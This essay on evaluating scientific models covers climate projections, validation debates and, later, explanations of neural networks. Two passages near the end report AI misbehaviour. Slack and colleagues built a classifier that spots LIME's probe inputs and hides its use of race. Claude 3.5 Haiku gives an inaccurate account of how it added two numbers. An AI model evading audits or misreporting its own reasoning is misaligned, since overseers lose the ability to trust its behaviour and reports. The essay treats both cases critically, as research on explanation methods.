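### Which statements survive

A model that can't predict the value of something on a given date may still support weaker statements. A century ago, the French physicist Pierre Duhem suggested that a conclusion from a model is useful only if it stays approximately true when the assumptions are only approximately true. Lam quotes a modern version from the mathematicians Guckenheimer and Holmes, who count a model's properties as physically relevant only if they survive small changes to the model. Robustness analysis is one way to check for this.

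Even when scientists can't predict an exact value, they can often predict a range. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the world by between 2.5 and 4°C in the long run. The width of the range allows for disagreement over clouds and other processes that the models represent poorly.

Long-run averages can also be right when individual predictions are wrong. If we run the pond equation from 0.300 and from 0.301 for long enough, both runs average 0.5, although their weekly values soon have nothing in common. Frigg and colleagues found that the two apprentices' probabilities, which hardly overlapped in week 8, looked alike again in weeks 16 and 32, when both had spread out over the range. They warn that this may not hold for other systems. The long-run averages of a model and its target can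 differ, and a target that keeps changing, like the climate, has no fixed long-run average.

The direction of a change is often the safest thing to predict. Nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the sun will be higher and the days longer. Even a predicted direction needs checking against other assumptions, as the poison example showed when the foxes fought. The Lucas critique undermines the claim that a government can permanently lower unemployment by raising inflation, but not the claim that unexpected inflation lowers it for a while.

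Frigg and colleagues object to climate forecasts that go well beyond such statements. Their example is UKCP09, a British project that gave probabilities for details as specific as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They add that their objection is no reason to doubt human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support.

A weaker statement is not always enough for the person who has to act. An engineer designing London's drains can't choose the width of a pipe knowing only that downpours will get heavier. She can use a range for how much heavier they will get, if she is willing to pay for a pipe that could cope with the top of it.

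## What tests of a model can and cannot show

Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking that the computer solves a model's equations correctly, and "validation" to mean checking that the equations suit the system the model represents. A model can pass either check and fail the other.

A simple program for the Lotka–Volterra equations calculates how fast the numbers of rabbits and foxes are changing, assumes that these rates stay the same for a tenth of a year, and then recalculates them. According to the equations, the populations always return to where they started, but in this program a small cycle gets about 25% wider each time round. An ecologist who trusted the output might think the populations on her island were heading for disaster. If she shortens the step to a hundredth of a year, the cycle widens by only about 2% each time, so the widening must come from the program.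 She can find this mistake without any field data, but correcting it doesn't show whether the equations describe real rabbits and foxes well.

Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that programmers can do this kind of checking with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

### The argument that nobody can verify a model

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Some of its examples came from Yucca Mountain, Nevada, where the US government was planning to bury nuclear waste. The Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

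In a 1994 paper, Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues define verifying a model as showing that it is true. They hold that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where we know every part and nothing from outside can interfere. A model of groundwater is never closed. It needs a number for how easily water passes through each block of rock, but a block may be kilometres wide and most measurements come from much smaller samples. Drilling enough holes to measure everything could change how the water flows. The measurements also depend on assumptions about the instruments.

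A match between a model and observations doesn't prove the model true. Suppose an author says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If we find her at home revising, we can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason. Successful predictions do support a model, especially if they are numerous and varied, but Oreskes and colleagues argue that this support is always partial.

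When hydrologists "verify" a calibrated model against data not used in the calibration, the model usually fits poorly, so they adjust it to fit those data as well. A review of five groundwater models whose predictions were later compared with events found that none had predicted accurately. Some such failures came from a wrong understanding of the system, and others from changes that nobody had anticipated.

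The logical argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives no special reason to distrust groundwater models, but the five failures do. Many modellers also reply that "validated" means a model has met certain requirements for a certain use, not that it has been proved true. Rykiel (1996) noted that some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible, which may be because they were using the word differently.

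"Validated" can reasonably mean that a model meets a set of requirements, but those requirements may themselves be inadequate. One group working on nuclear waste said that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in this case complying with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. People who live near the site are also likely to hear "validated" as "correct". A modeller who uses the word should therefore say which requirements the model met and who chose them.

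### A failed test doesn't identify the mistake

Suppose the ecologist uses the poison from the earlier example, expects about 30 rabbits, and counts 20. The foxes may fight each other, the poison may kill more rabbits than she assumed, her assistants may have overlooked some rabbits in the long grass, or the program may have a bug. Her prediction depended on all of her assumptions together, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, or the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

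A failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the theory or some other assumption is wrong. Urbain Le Verrier faced this problem twice. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, he kept Newton's laws and correctly blamed an unknown planet, and his calculations led to the discovery of Neptune. He later explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in the same way, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet called Vulcan that didn't exist. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit came from Newton's theory of gravity.

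Scientists can often narrow down the possibilities by testing assumptions separately. The ecologist could send her assistants into a fenced field with a known number of rabbits and see how many they count. If they find nearly all of them, she has to look for the mistake elsewhere.

### Many versions of a model can pass

Passing a test has a similar weakness, because several versions of a model may pass it. The hydrologist Keith Beven calls this equifinality. Suppose the ecologist's island has held steady at 25 rabbits and 10 foxes for years, and she calibrates the Lotka–Volterra model to match. All three sets of parameters in the table fit her counts perfectly. (The parameters are in the same order as before: rabbit growth, rabbits killed, new foxes and fox deaths.)

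| Parameters | Balance | Balance with poison | Length of a small cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.02, 0.004, 0.1 | 25 rabbits, 10 foxes | 50 rabbits, 5 foxes | 44 years |
| 1, 0.1, 0.02, 0.5 | 25 rabbits, 10 foxes | 30 rabbits, 9 foxes | 8.9 years |
| 2, 0.2, 0.04, 1 | 25 rabbits, 10 foxes | 27.5 rabbits, 9.5 foxes | 4.4 years |

Multiplying all four parameters by the same number changes only how fast everything happens. The steady populations stay the same, so counting them for another 20 years would not help her choose between the versions. But the poison adds the same 0.1 to the death rates in each version, which affects slow-breeding animals much more.

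Beven and Andrew Binley proposed in 1992 that hydrologists should keep every parameter set that fits acceptably and forecast with all of them. Using this method, the ecologist would report that the poison will leave between 27.5 and 50 rabbits. Reporting the range is more honest than picking one set, although she still has to decide what counts as an acceptable fit.

Oreskes and colleagues say that when two models give the same results, scientists can choose between them only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or personal preference. This is too pessimistic if they mean all possible results rather than just those compared so far. The ecologist could measure how fast the rabbits breed without foxes, or remove a few animals and time the cycle that follows. Either test would quickly rule out two of the three versions.

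### Counting the same data twice

If the ecologist calibrates her model on ten years of animal counts, it will probably match those counts fairly well. Many climate scientists would say this match can't be evidence for the model, because she used the same counts to choose its parameters. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this ban on "double-counting" is a mistake.

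They rely mainly on the Bayesian account of evidence, on which data support one hypothesis over another if the first made the data more probable. Their example compares two families of models, straight lines and curves:

y = at + b

y = at² + b

In both, a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are 16 lines and 16 curves. Suppose we measure y at times 1, 2 and 3 and get 3, 5 and 7, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The line y = 2t + 1 fits exactly. The best-fitting curve, y = t² + 1, gives 2, 5 and 10, so it misses by 1, 0 and 3.

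The probability of the data under each line or curve is proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of the squared misses. This factor is 1 for the best line and e^(−5), or about 0.007, for the best curve. If all 16 members of a family were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the data under the whole family is the average of the probabilities under its members. The average for the lines is about 250 times the average for the curves. So the same three measurements show which values of a and b are likely and are strong evidence for lines over curves.

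The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to fill in the details of a general theory support the detailed version but not the general theory. He thinks that when the general theory does seem to gain support, part of the data fixed the details and only the rest tested the theory. Here, two measurements would fix the line and the third would test it. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data can throw away information about the parameters. When every measurement may be slightly off, all three help us estimate the line.

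The factor of 250 depends on the limits we put on a and b. If a and b could be any numbers, the curve y = 0.49t² + 2.71 would come within about 0.3 of every measurement, and the best curve would fit almost as well as the best line. So calibration data support a family of models only if the family could easily have failed to fit them. This is probably what is right about the ban, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything.

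Climate scientists sometimes double-count without describing it that way. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to estimate how much aerosols (tiny airborne particles) cool the Earth. They compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones, and all of the best-fitting models included both. The same temperatures therefore narrowed the estimate of aerosol cooling and favoured the models that included natural influences.

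Steele and Werndl rule out updating on the same evidence twice. Multiplying 250 by 250 would treat three measurements as six. They compare this to a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring found at the scene, then cites the earring as further evidence against her. Modellers can accidentally do the same if past temperatures have already influenced which models they consider plausible. Some scientists also doubt that past data are relevant to a future climate unlike any we have observed, and holding back some of those data doesn't address that doubt.

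Werndl (2016) points out in *Calibration and Confirmation in Geophysical Models* that the dispute depends partly on which theory of evidence one accepts. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) find that cross-validation supports part of the case against double-counting. In cross-validation, the modeller fits the model to some of the data, checks how well it predicts the rest, and repeats this with different parts of the data left out.

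The calculation above also assumes that we know every model the researcher tried. When she may have reported only the one that succeeded, testing it on new data is still safer.

### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) thinks the question we have asked so far, whether data support a model, is usually the wrong one, because modellers know from the start that their models are false. For example, we know without a test that a model is false if it assumes foxes never get full. The question can also lead to misplaced confidence, because people who see a model match observations well may trust its other results, even where its simplifications make them unreliable.

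She proposes testing whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose, and defines this in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, which can happen by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Whether it is adequate depends on five things:

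- Purpose: to predict whether the water will exceed certain danger levels during the next 48 hours.
- Target: the surge at particular places on the American coast.
- Users: forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center.
- Method: the procedure they follow to make a forecast with the model.
- Circumstances: the usual ones, including working computers and a climate like today's.

Changing any of these can make the model inadequate. If forecasters estimate the starting values badly and one of the model's idealizations amplifies their errors, the forecasts may be useless, though the same model might do well with a better estimation method. Very accurate equations can fail to explain anything to people who find them too complicated to follow, and a delicate classroom model can fail because the building vibrates.

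There may also be several good ways to build a model for the same job. A forecaster can keep every error small or accept larger errors that reliably cancel out. This makes it harder to judge a model one part at a time. A large error in one component would count against the model's accuracy, but the model might still be adequate if another component offsets the error.

### Testing for adequacy

The claim that a storm-surge model is adequate for a type of use is a hypothesis that can be true or false, even though the model contains many idealizations. The most direct test is to try the model in a sample of such uses. Suppose an adequate model must be right at least 95% of the time. A model that was right less often than that would have less than a 5% chance of getting 59 forecasts in a row right, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. By the same standard, 20 successes in a row rule out only success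 rates below about 86%. The forecasts also have to be a fair sample, because a model could get 59 mild storms right and still fail in a severe one.

Sometimes nobody wants to run a direct test of a model, as in Parker's example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists can test it on other materials released elsewhere, but if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, success there may be only weak evidence that the model will work for the reactor. Scientists can also learn about a model from how it is built, without running it. For example, a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab of still water can't show how currents will change.

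Evaluators used several of these methods to test a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners wanted to use the model to compare ways to prevent floods and droughts until 2100. The evaluators checked whether it correctly showed when past lake levels had crossed the thresholds at which damage begins. They also asked experts whether the model's results for changes to the dikes looked plausible. The model also had to be fast, because the planners wanted to compare many options within five years.

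The evaluators couldn't test the model directly, because the planners were considering several possible future climates and at most one of them will happen. The evaluators concluded that the model was adequate, but Parker observes that they didn't explain why passing these particular checks was enough. Asking experts is also a fairly weak test, because a model that contains the experts' own mistakes will look plausible to them.

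Climate scientists already judge some models by whether they suit a particular purpose. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave less weight to some recent models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

### Objections to judging models by purpose

Joel Katzav objects that we often can't tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a stated margin. He suggests asking instead whether its results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly things we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. This answers Katzav, but it doesn't help a planner who needs predictions to within a stated margin. Parker also accepts that evaluators may sometimes remain unsure whether a model is adequate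 for anything important.

Parker's view can count an excellent model as inadequate because its users are confused, which may also seem unfair. She answers that the verdict applies only to those users in those circumstances, and that the best remedy may be to train them. Some may worry that her view makes convenience as important as accuracy. She agrees that accuracy is valuable for many purposes, but points out that a model that takes too long to run can make a project fail just as surely as an inaccurate one.

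A harder problem arises when the people who make a data set or model don't know who will use it. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, judge scientific data by the same standard, adequacy for purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this can be a poor standard when one group produces data and another uses them, and gives an example from microbiome research. The problem also seems to affect models that anyone can download, because their makers can't test them for purposes they don't know about. The makers can publish what they did test, but they have to leave users to test the model for other purposes.

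Purposes can also bring in values other than knowledge. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, regard this as an advantage because it lets scientific assessment take such values into account. It is hard to see how anyone could decide how often a flood warning may be wrong without considering what floods and false alarms do to people, though someone who wants to keep such values out of science may regard their inclusion as a drawback.

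### Seventeen projections of global warming

Some early climate projections are now old enough to test directly. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of the Earth's average surface temperature with what happened after they were published. Fourteen came from eleven papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the other three from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The comparisons ran to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. The modellers could not have calibrated their models on temperatures that had not yet been measured, so there was no double-counting.

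Hausfather and colleagues counted a projection as matching the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections matched. Four gave too much warming and three gave too little.

A projection can go wrong because the model gets the physics wrong or because someone guessed the inputs wrongly. The main inputs are future emissions, which affect the climate through "forcing", the change they cause in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much warming each model gave per unit of forcing:

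implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activities, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a model warms by 0.5°C when forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, its implied response is 1.85°C. A model with the right physics should give about the right response even if its modellers expected too much pollution.

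On this comparison, 14 of the 17 projections matched. The table lists the eight projections that failed at least one comparison, each named after the scientists who made it. The numbers in brackets are skill scores, where 1 means a perfect projection and 0 means one no better than forecasting no change.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell, 1970 | matched (0.91) | too high (0.41) |
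| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | too low (0.19) | too low (0.42) |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | too high (0.67) | matched (0.79) |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | too high (0.76) | matched (0.82) |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 2a | too low (0.77) | matched (0.87) |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | too high (0.38) | matched (0.81) |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | too high (0.48) | matched (0.79) |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | too low (0.66) | too high (0.28) |

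The number of matches rose from 10 to 14 because five projections passed only the comparison of warming per unit of forcing, while one passed only the comparison of warming over time. James Hansen's scenario B is the best known of the five, because he presented his results to the US Congress in 1988. It projected about 54% too much warming, but its forcing also grew 27% too fast, mainly because it overestimated methane and a group of industrial gases. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore still about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21). That is within the uncertainty of the comparison, so the projection counts as a match, even though errors in its inputs explain only about half of the excess warming.

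Scenario C came from the same model, so its failure needs another explanation. Its forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. The real climate takes time to respond to forcing, so dividing warming by forcing works poorly when warming and forcing follow such different paths. Hausfather and colleagues treat this failure as a limitation of their method.

Mitchell's projection shows the opposite problem. He and several other modellers in the 1970s assumed that the air would respond to forcing immediately. This ignored the heat that the oceans absorb and made the response too strong. They also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors largely cancelled out, so the projected temperatures were about right.

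This is why the average skill score was 0.69 on both comparisons, although more projections passed the second. The second comparison also has a wider margin of error for several of the early models, which makes it easier for them to pass. RealClimate (2019), a website where the research team explained the results, concluded that they should increase our confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". A modest increase in confidence seems fair, but that description doesn't fit all of the models in the study.

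Correcting for inputs is the right way to test whether the physics is sound. It doesn't help someone who relied on scenario B in 1988 to plan for the temperature in 2017, because she needed the inputs to be right too. The study also tests only the global average temperature, so its results are at best indirect evidence about rainfall in London.

### Why agreement among climate models is weak evidence

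The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, because three of them came from Hansen's 1988 model, and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used simple models that scientists had tuned to match the results of larger ones. Today's climate models are also related. Research groups build new models from old ones and exchange code, and several European models use the same ocean program, NEMO. Reto Knutti and colleagues traced these relationships in a 2013 paper, *Climate model genealogy*.

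We can estimate how much difference this makes. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With 17 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 17/9, or about 1.9. Even a thousand such models would be worth only about two independent ones, because averaging can't remove the errors that they share.

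Robustness analysis has the same weakness when the models share an assumption, as the projections from the 1970s did. Five of them gave a response to forcing at the high end of what the observations allow, probably because all five assumed that the air responds immediately, without the delay caused by the ocean. Someone who compared only these models in 1977 might have taken their agreement as evidence that the response was right.

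## Explanations of AI systems as models of those systems

People had written the mistake that those five projections shared into the models, so climate scientists could find it. Nobody writes down the assumptions of a neural network, and an engineer can read all of its parameters, often billions, without learning why it gives a particular output. Researchers call such a system a black box.

People ask both whether a network can explain what it makes predictions about, such as a disease, and whether an explanation of the network is a good model of the network. The answers can differ. For example, we can fully understand a straight line that relates age to cancer risk and still not know what causes cancer.

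### Can a black box explain a disease?

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that the main obstacle to learning from neural networks is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target, rather than the networks' opacity. Schelling's board model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, and people can learn this without following every counter or knowing which programming language a simulation of it uses. But the model couldn't explain segregation in any real city until social scientists collected evidence about why people move, many years later.

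She then compares three networks that are equally opaque. The first labels photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (Its makers trained it mostly on white skin, so this doesn't extend to everyone.)

The network Deep Patient forecasts dozens of diseases from hospital records, but it did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test doesn't distinguish one patient from another. If so, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and it can't yet explain why patients fall ill.

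The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from their photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. The figure for women was 83%. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which the theory doesn't explain. Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must determine how much we can learn from each.

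The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that her comparison shows only that the link matters, not that opacity is harmless. We can ignore how a computer calculates 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 because we know what it is calculating, but we don't know what a network that classifies handwritten digits is calculating. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and nobody has a short rule for which digit each one shows, whereas Schelling's rules fit in a sentence.

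They also argue that researchers often can't check the link without knowing what the network relies on. In a well-known case, Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 a set of hospital data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A program trained on these data learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It could predict well for past patients and still be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home.

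Good performance on the training data doesn't rule out such problems. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training pictures, so that "dog" might go with a picture of a lorry. Networks still learned to reproduce nearly all of the shuffled labels.

Räz and Beisbart seem right that the two questions are connected in practice. Sullivan is also right that learning how a network works wouldn't be enough. A doctor who discovered that the program counted asthma as a good sign would still need to know about the intensive care to see why the program was wrong. Both sides accept that networks can suggest hypotheses, but they disagree about whether networks can do more than that while nobody knows how they work. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) discusses Sullivan's idea by treating networks as phenomenological models, which describe a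 regularity without representing what produces it.

### Does a network represent its target?

Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that neural networks can represent things without closely resembling them, as highly idealized toy models such as the Lotka–Volterra equations do. For example, one network turns a mole into a grid of numbers, using pictures shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, which look less like skin than the originals do. We can still learn about moles from the network if we know how its features correspond to features of moles, just as we can learn what Barack Obama looks like from a photograph with inverted colours if we know to invert them back.

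Learning about real moles from a neural network takes two translations. The first turns the network's millions of parameters into features that people can understand, such as uneven pigment, and the second turns those features into a claim about moles. The first translation itself relies on an idealized model, so errors can enter at both steps. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) concludes that networks represent their targets and are best understood as highly idealized models.

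Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists who use networks rarely translate parts of the network into parts of the target. An ecologist can point to the 0.5 in the fox equation and reason about the death of foxes, whereas the user of a typical network just applies its output to the world. Kieval doubts that this is enough for scientific representation, unless we stretch the idea to cover almost any useful calculation.

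Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers build in what they know about the target. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has layers designed around the triangle inequality. If one part of a protein is 4 units from a second, and the second is 5 units from a third, the first and third can't be more than 9 units apart. Nobody can interpret the network's parameters, but Kieval thinks such constraints give scientists some reason to believe the network has learned real features of proteins.

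Experiments on planetary orbits bear on this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2 on simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately. To find out whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's formula is

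F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formula they recovered was nonsensical, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), investigated why. Under Newton's laws, a planet's present position and velocity determine where it goes next, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. A network that is given a long stretch of the path can instead fit an ellipse to it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When the researchers limited the network to the most recent positions, it did form internal quantities that matched Newton's forces. This supports Kieval's point about design, although the researchers already knew the right law, and a biologist studying an unfamiliar disease would not.

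### A surrogate in one formula

To explain a network, researchers often build a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the network so that people can study it. An early and influential method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one output at a time. LIME chooses the surrogate g that makes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

as small as possible, where f is the network. L measures how badly the surrogate's outputs fit the network's. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features the surrogate uses. And π gives more weight to inputs close to the case in question. Stachowiak's three features of models are all here: L judges the mapping, Ω enforces simplification, and π is a pragmatic restriction, because it limits where the surrogate may stand in for the network.

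Suppose a hospital's network gives each patient a risk score of

(T − 37)² + 0.1v

where T is body temperature in °C and v is the number of previous visits. (In reality, nobody would know the formula.) To explain the score of a patient at 39°C, LIME asks for the scores of similar imaginary patients. At 38, 39 and 40°C, the temperature part of the score is 1, 4 and 9, and the straight line that fits these best rises by 4 points per degree. If the number of visits varies by one either way, ignoring it adds only about 0.01 to the squared error for each imaginary patient, so even a small penalty for complexity removes it. The explanation is then "the score is high because of the fever".

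The line depends heavily on which patients count:

| Temperatures included | Change in score per extra degree |
| --- | --- |
| 38 to 40°C | +4 |
| 34 to 36°C | −4 |
| 34 to 40°C | 0 |

Someone who fitted one line to everybody would conclude that temperature doesn't matter. Applying the feverish patient's line to a temperature of 35°C would give a temperature score of about −11 instead of the true score of 4.

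LIME usually sets the weights with a bell-shaped formula, e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the case in question. If σ is one degree, an imaginary patient one degree away gets a weight of 0.37, and a patient two degrees away gets 0.02. The user has to choose σ, and often no choice is obviously right. LIME also picks the imaginary cases at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

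Even so, such an explanation can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which the wolves always stood in snow. They showed its results to 27 graduate students, and 10 of them trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it.

### Must explanations mislead?

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts and hospitals shouldn't rely on surrogates at all. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation worth having must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin says this means people can't trust the explanation.

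Her other, more serious objection is that a surrogate can match a network's outputs for entirely different reasons. Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone with a low income and accepts everyone else. Of 100 applicants, half live in the north of a city and half in the south. If 45 of the northerners and 5 of the southerners have low incomes, the rule "refuse northerners" matches the network's decisions on 90 of the 100 applications, although the network has no information about where anyone lives.

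Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, which such programs use. Rudin says COMPAS may not depend on race except through these correlations. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

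Cynthia Rudin recommends using a model that people can understand in the first place. A program with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of these wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73.

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates by comparing them to idealized models in science, such as the ideal gas law. He thinks LIME's distortions help people understand a network. A straight line is simple enough to follow. Setting a feature's influence to exactly zero shows that it made little difference. Looking only at nearby cases picks out the changes that matter to the person affected. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped, not whether a vastly higher one would have.

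This is a reply to the claim that an explanation is worthless because it is partly wrong. Even Rudin's 10% may be harmless if users know which cases it covers, as engineers know not to use the gas law at very high pressures. The argument doesn't justify the rule about northerners, and Fleisher doesn't mean it to, because he requires an explanation to capture real causes. We can test whether an explanation does this by changing one input at a time. Changing only an applicant's address leaves the network's output the same, but raising her income enough changes it.

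LIME makes changes like these, but it can still be fooled. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided cases by race when it received real people's data. LIME's imaginary people tend to have odd combinations of features, so the classifier could detect them and use a harmless feature instead. LIME then reported the harmless feature as the reason for the classifier's decisions, because its surrogate matched how the classifier treated imaginary people, not real ones.

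Fleisher accepts that many current explanations may not be well supported. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to distinguish legitimate idealizations from deceptive distortions in an explanation, and concludes that leading methods often fail. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's advice is hard to reject when a simple model does the job equally well, but nobody has a comparably simple alternative to a chatbot.

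### Attribution graphs

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a much more detailed kind of surrogate in March 2025. A language model like Claude breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It does this in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each token. The neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things.

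Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the transcoder had up to 30 million "features", of which only a few were active at any moment. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as Texas or rhymes. Training rewarded the transcoder for reproducing the neurons' output and penalized it for activating many features, so its objective, like LIME's, has one term for fit and one for complexity.

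Replacing the neurons with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". In tests on a smaller, 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for about half of the prompts, which is a poor match by Rudin's standard.

To explain the original model's output on a single prompt, the researchers also copy the attention patterns from its run on that prompt and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the neurons. If the neurons produce 10 and the features produce 7, the error term is 3. The resulting "local replacement model" matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

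The exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder that always produced 0 would also match, with error terms supplying the entire output. The surrogate doesn't explain whatever the original calculates in the missing 3. It also can't explain why the model moved information from one token and not another, because the researchers copied the attention patterns.

Fixing these things, however, makes the influence of each feature on the next a simple sum, which the researchers can draw as an arrow in a diagram called an attribution graph. They delete the weakest arrows and group similar features by hand.

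In one example, a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A weaker path leads directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph implies that changing the state should change the city. The researchers tested this on the original model, which has no error terms that could hide a failure. When they suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, the model output "Sacramento", and when they added features for Georgia instead, it output "Atlanta".

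Such a test is much stronger than checking that outputs match, because the rule about northerners would fail it. Passing it still doesn't show that the graph is complete. The Texas features could be one of several causes of the answer, and a large enough change to them may alter the answer even if they normally have only a small effect on it.

The graphs can also expose other bad explanations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, it wrongly said it had used the method taught in school, carrying the 1. A chatbot's explanation of its own calculation is also a model of that calculation, and can be inaccurate like any other model.

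The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is useful because the published examples are mostly successes, and someone who read only the Dallas example might expect every graph to be as clear.

### Many explanations of one network

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests, just as several sets of parameters fitted the ecologist's steady counts of rabbits and foxes. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in 2025 with networks small enough to check every possibility. One task was "exclusive or": given two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. People can calculate this in more than one way, for example:

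| A | B | "A or B" and not "A and B" | "A but not B" or "B but not A" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

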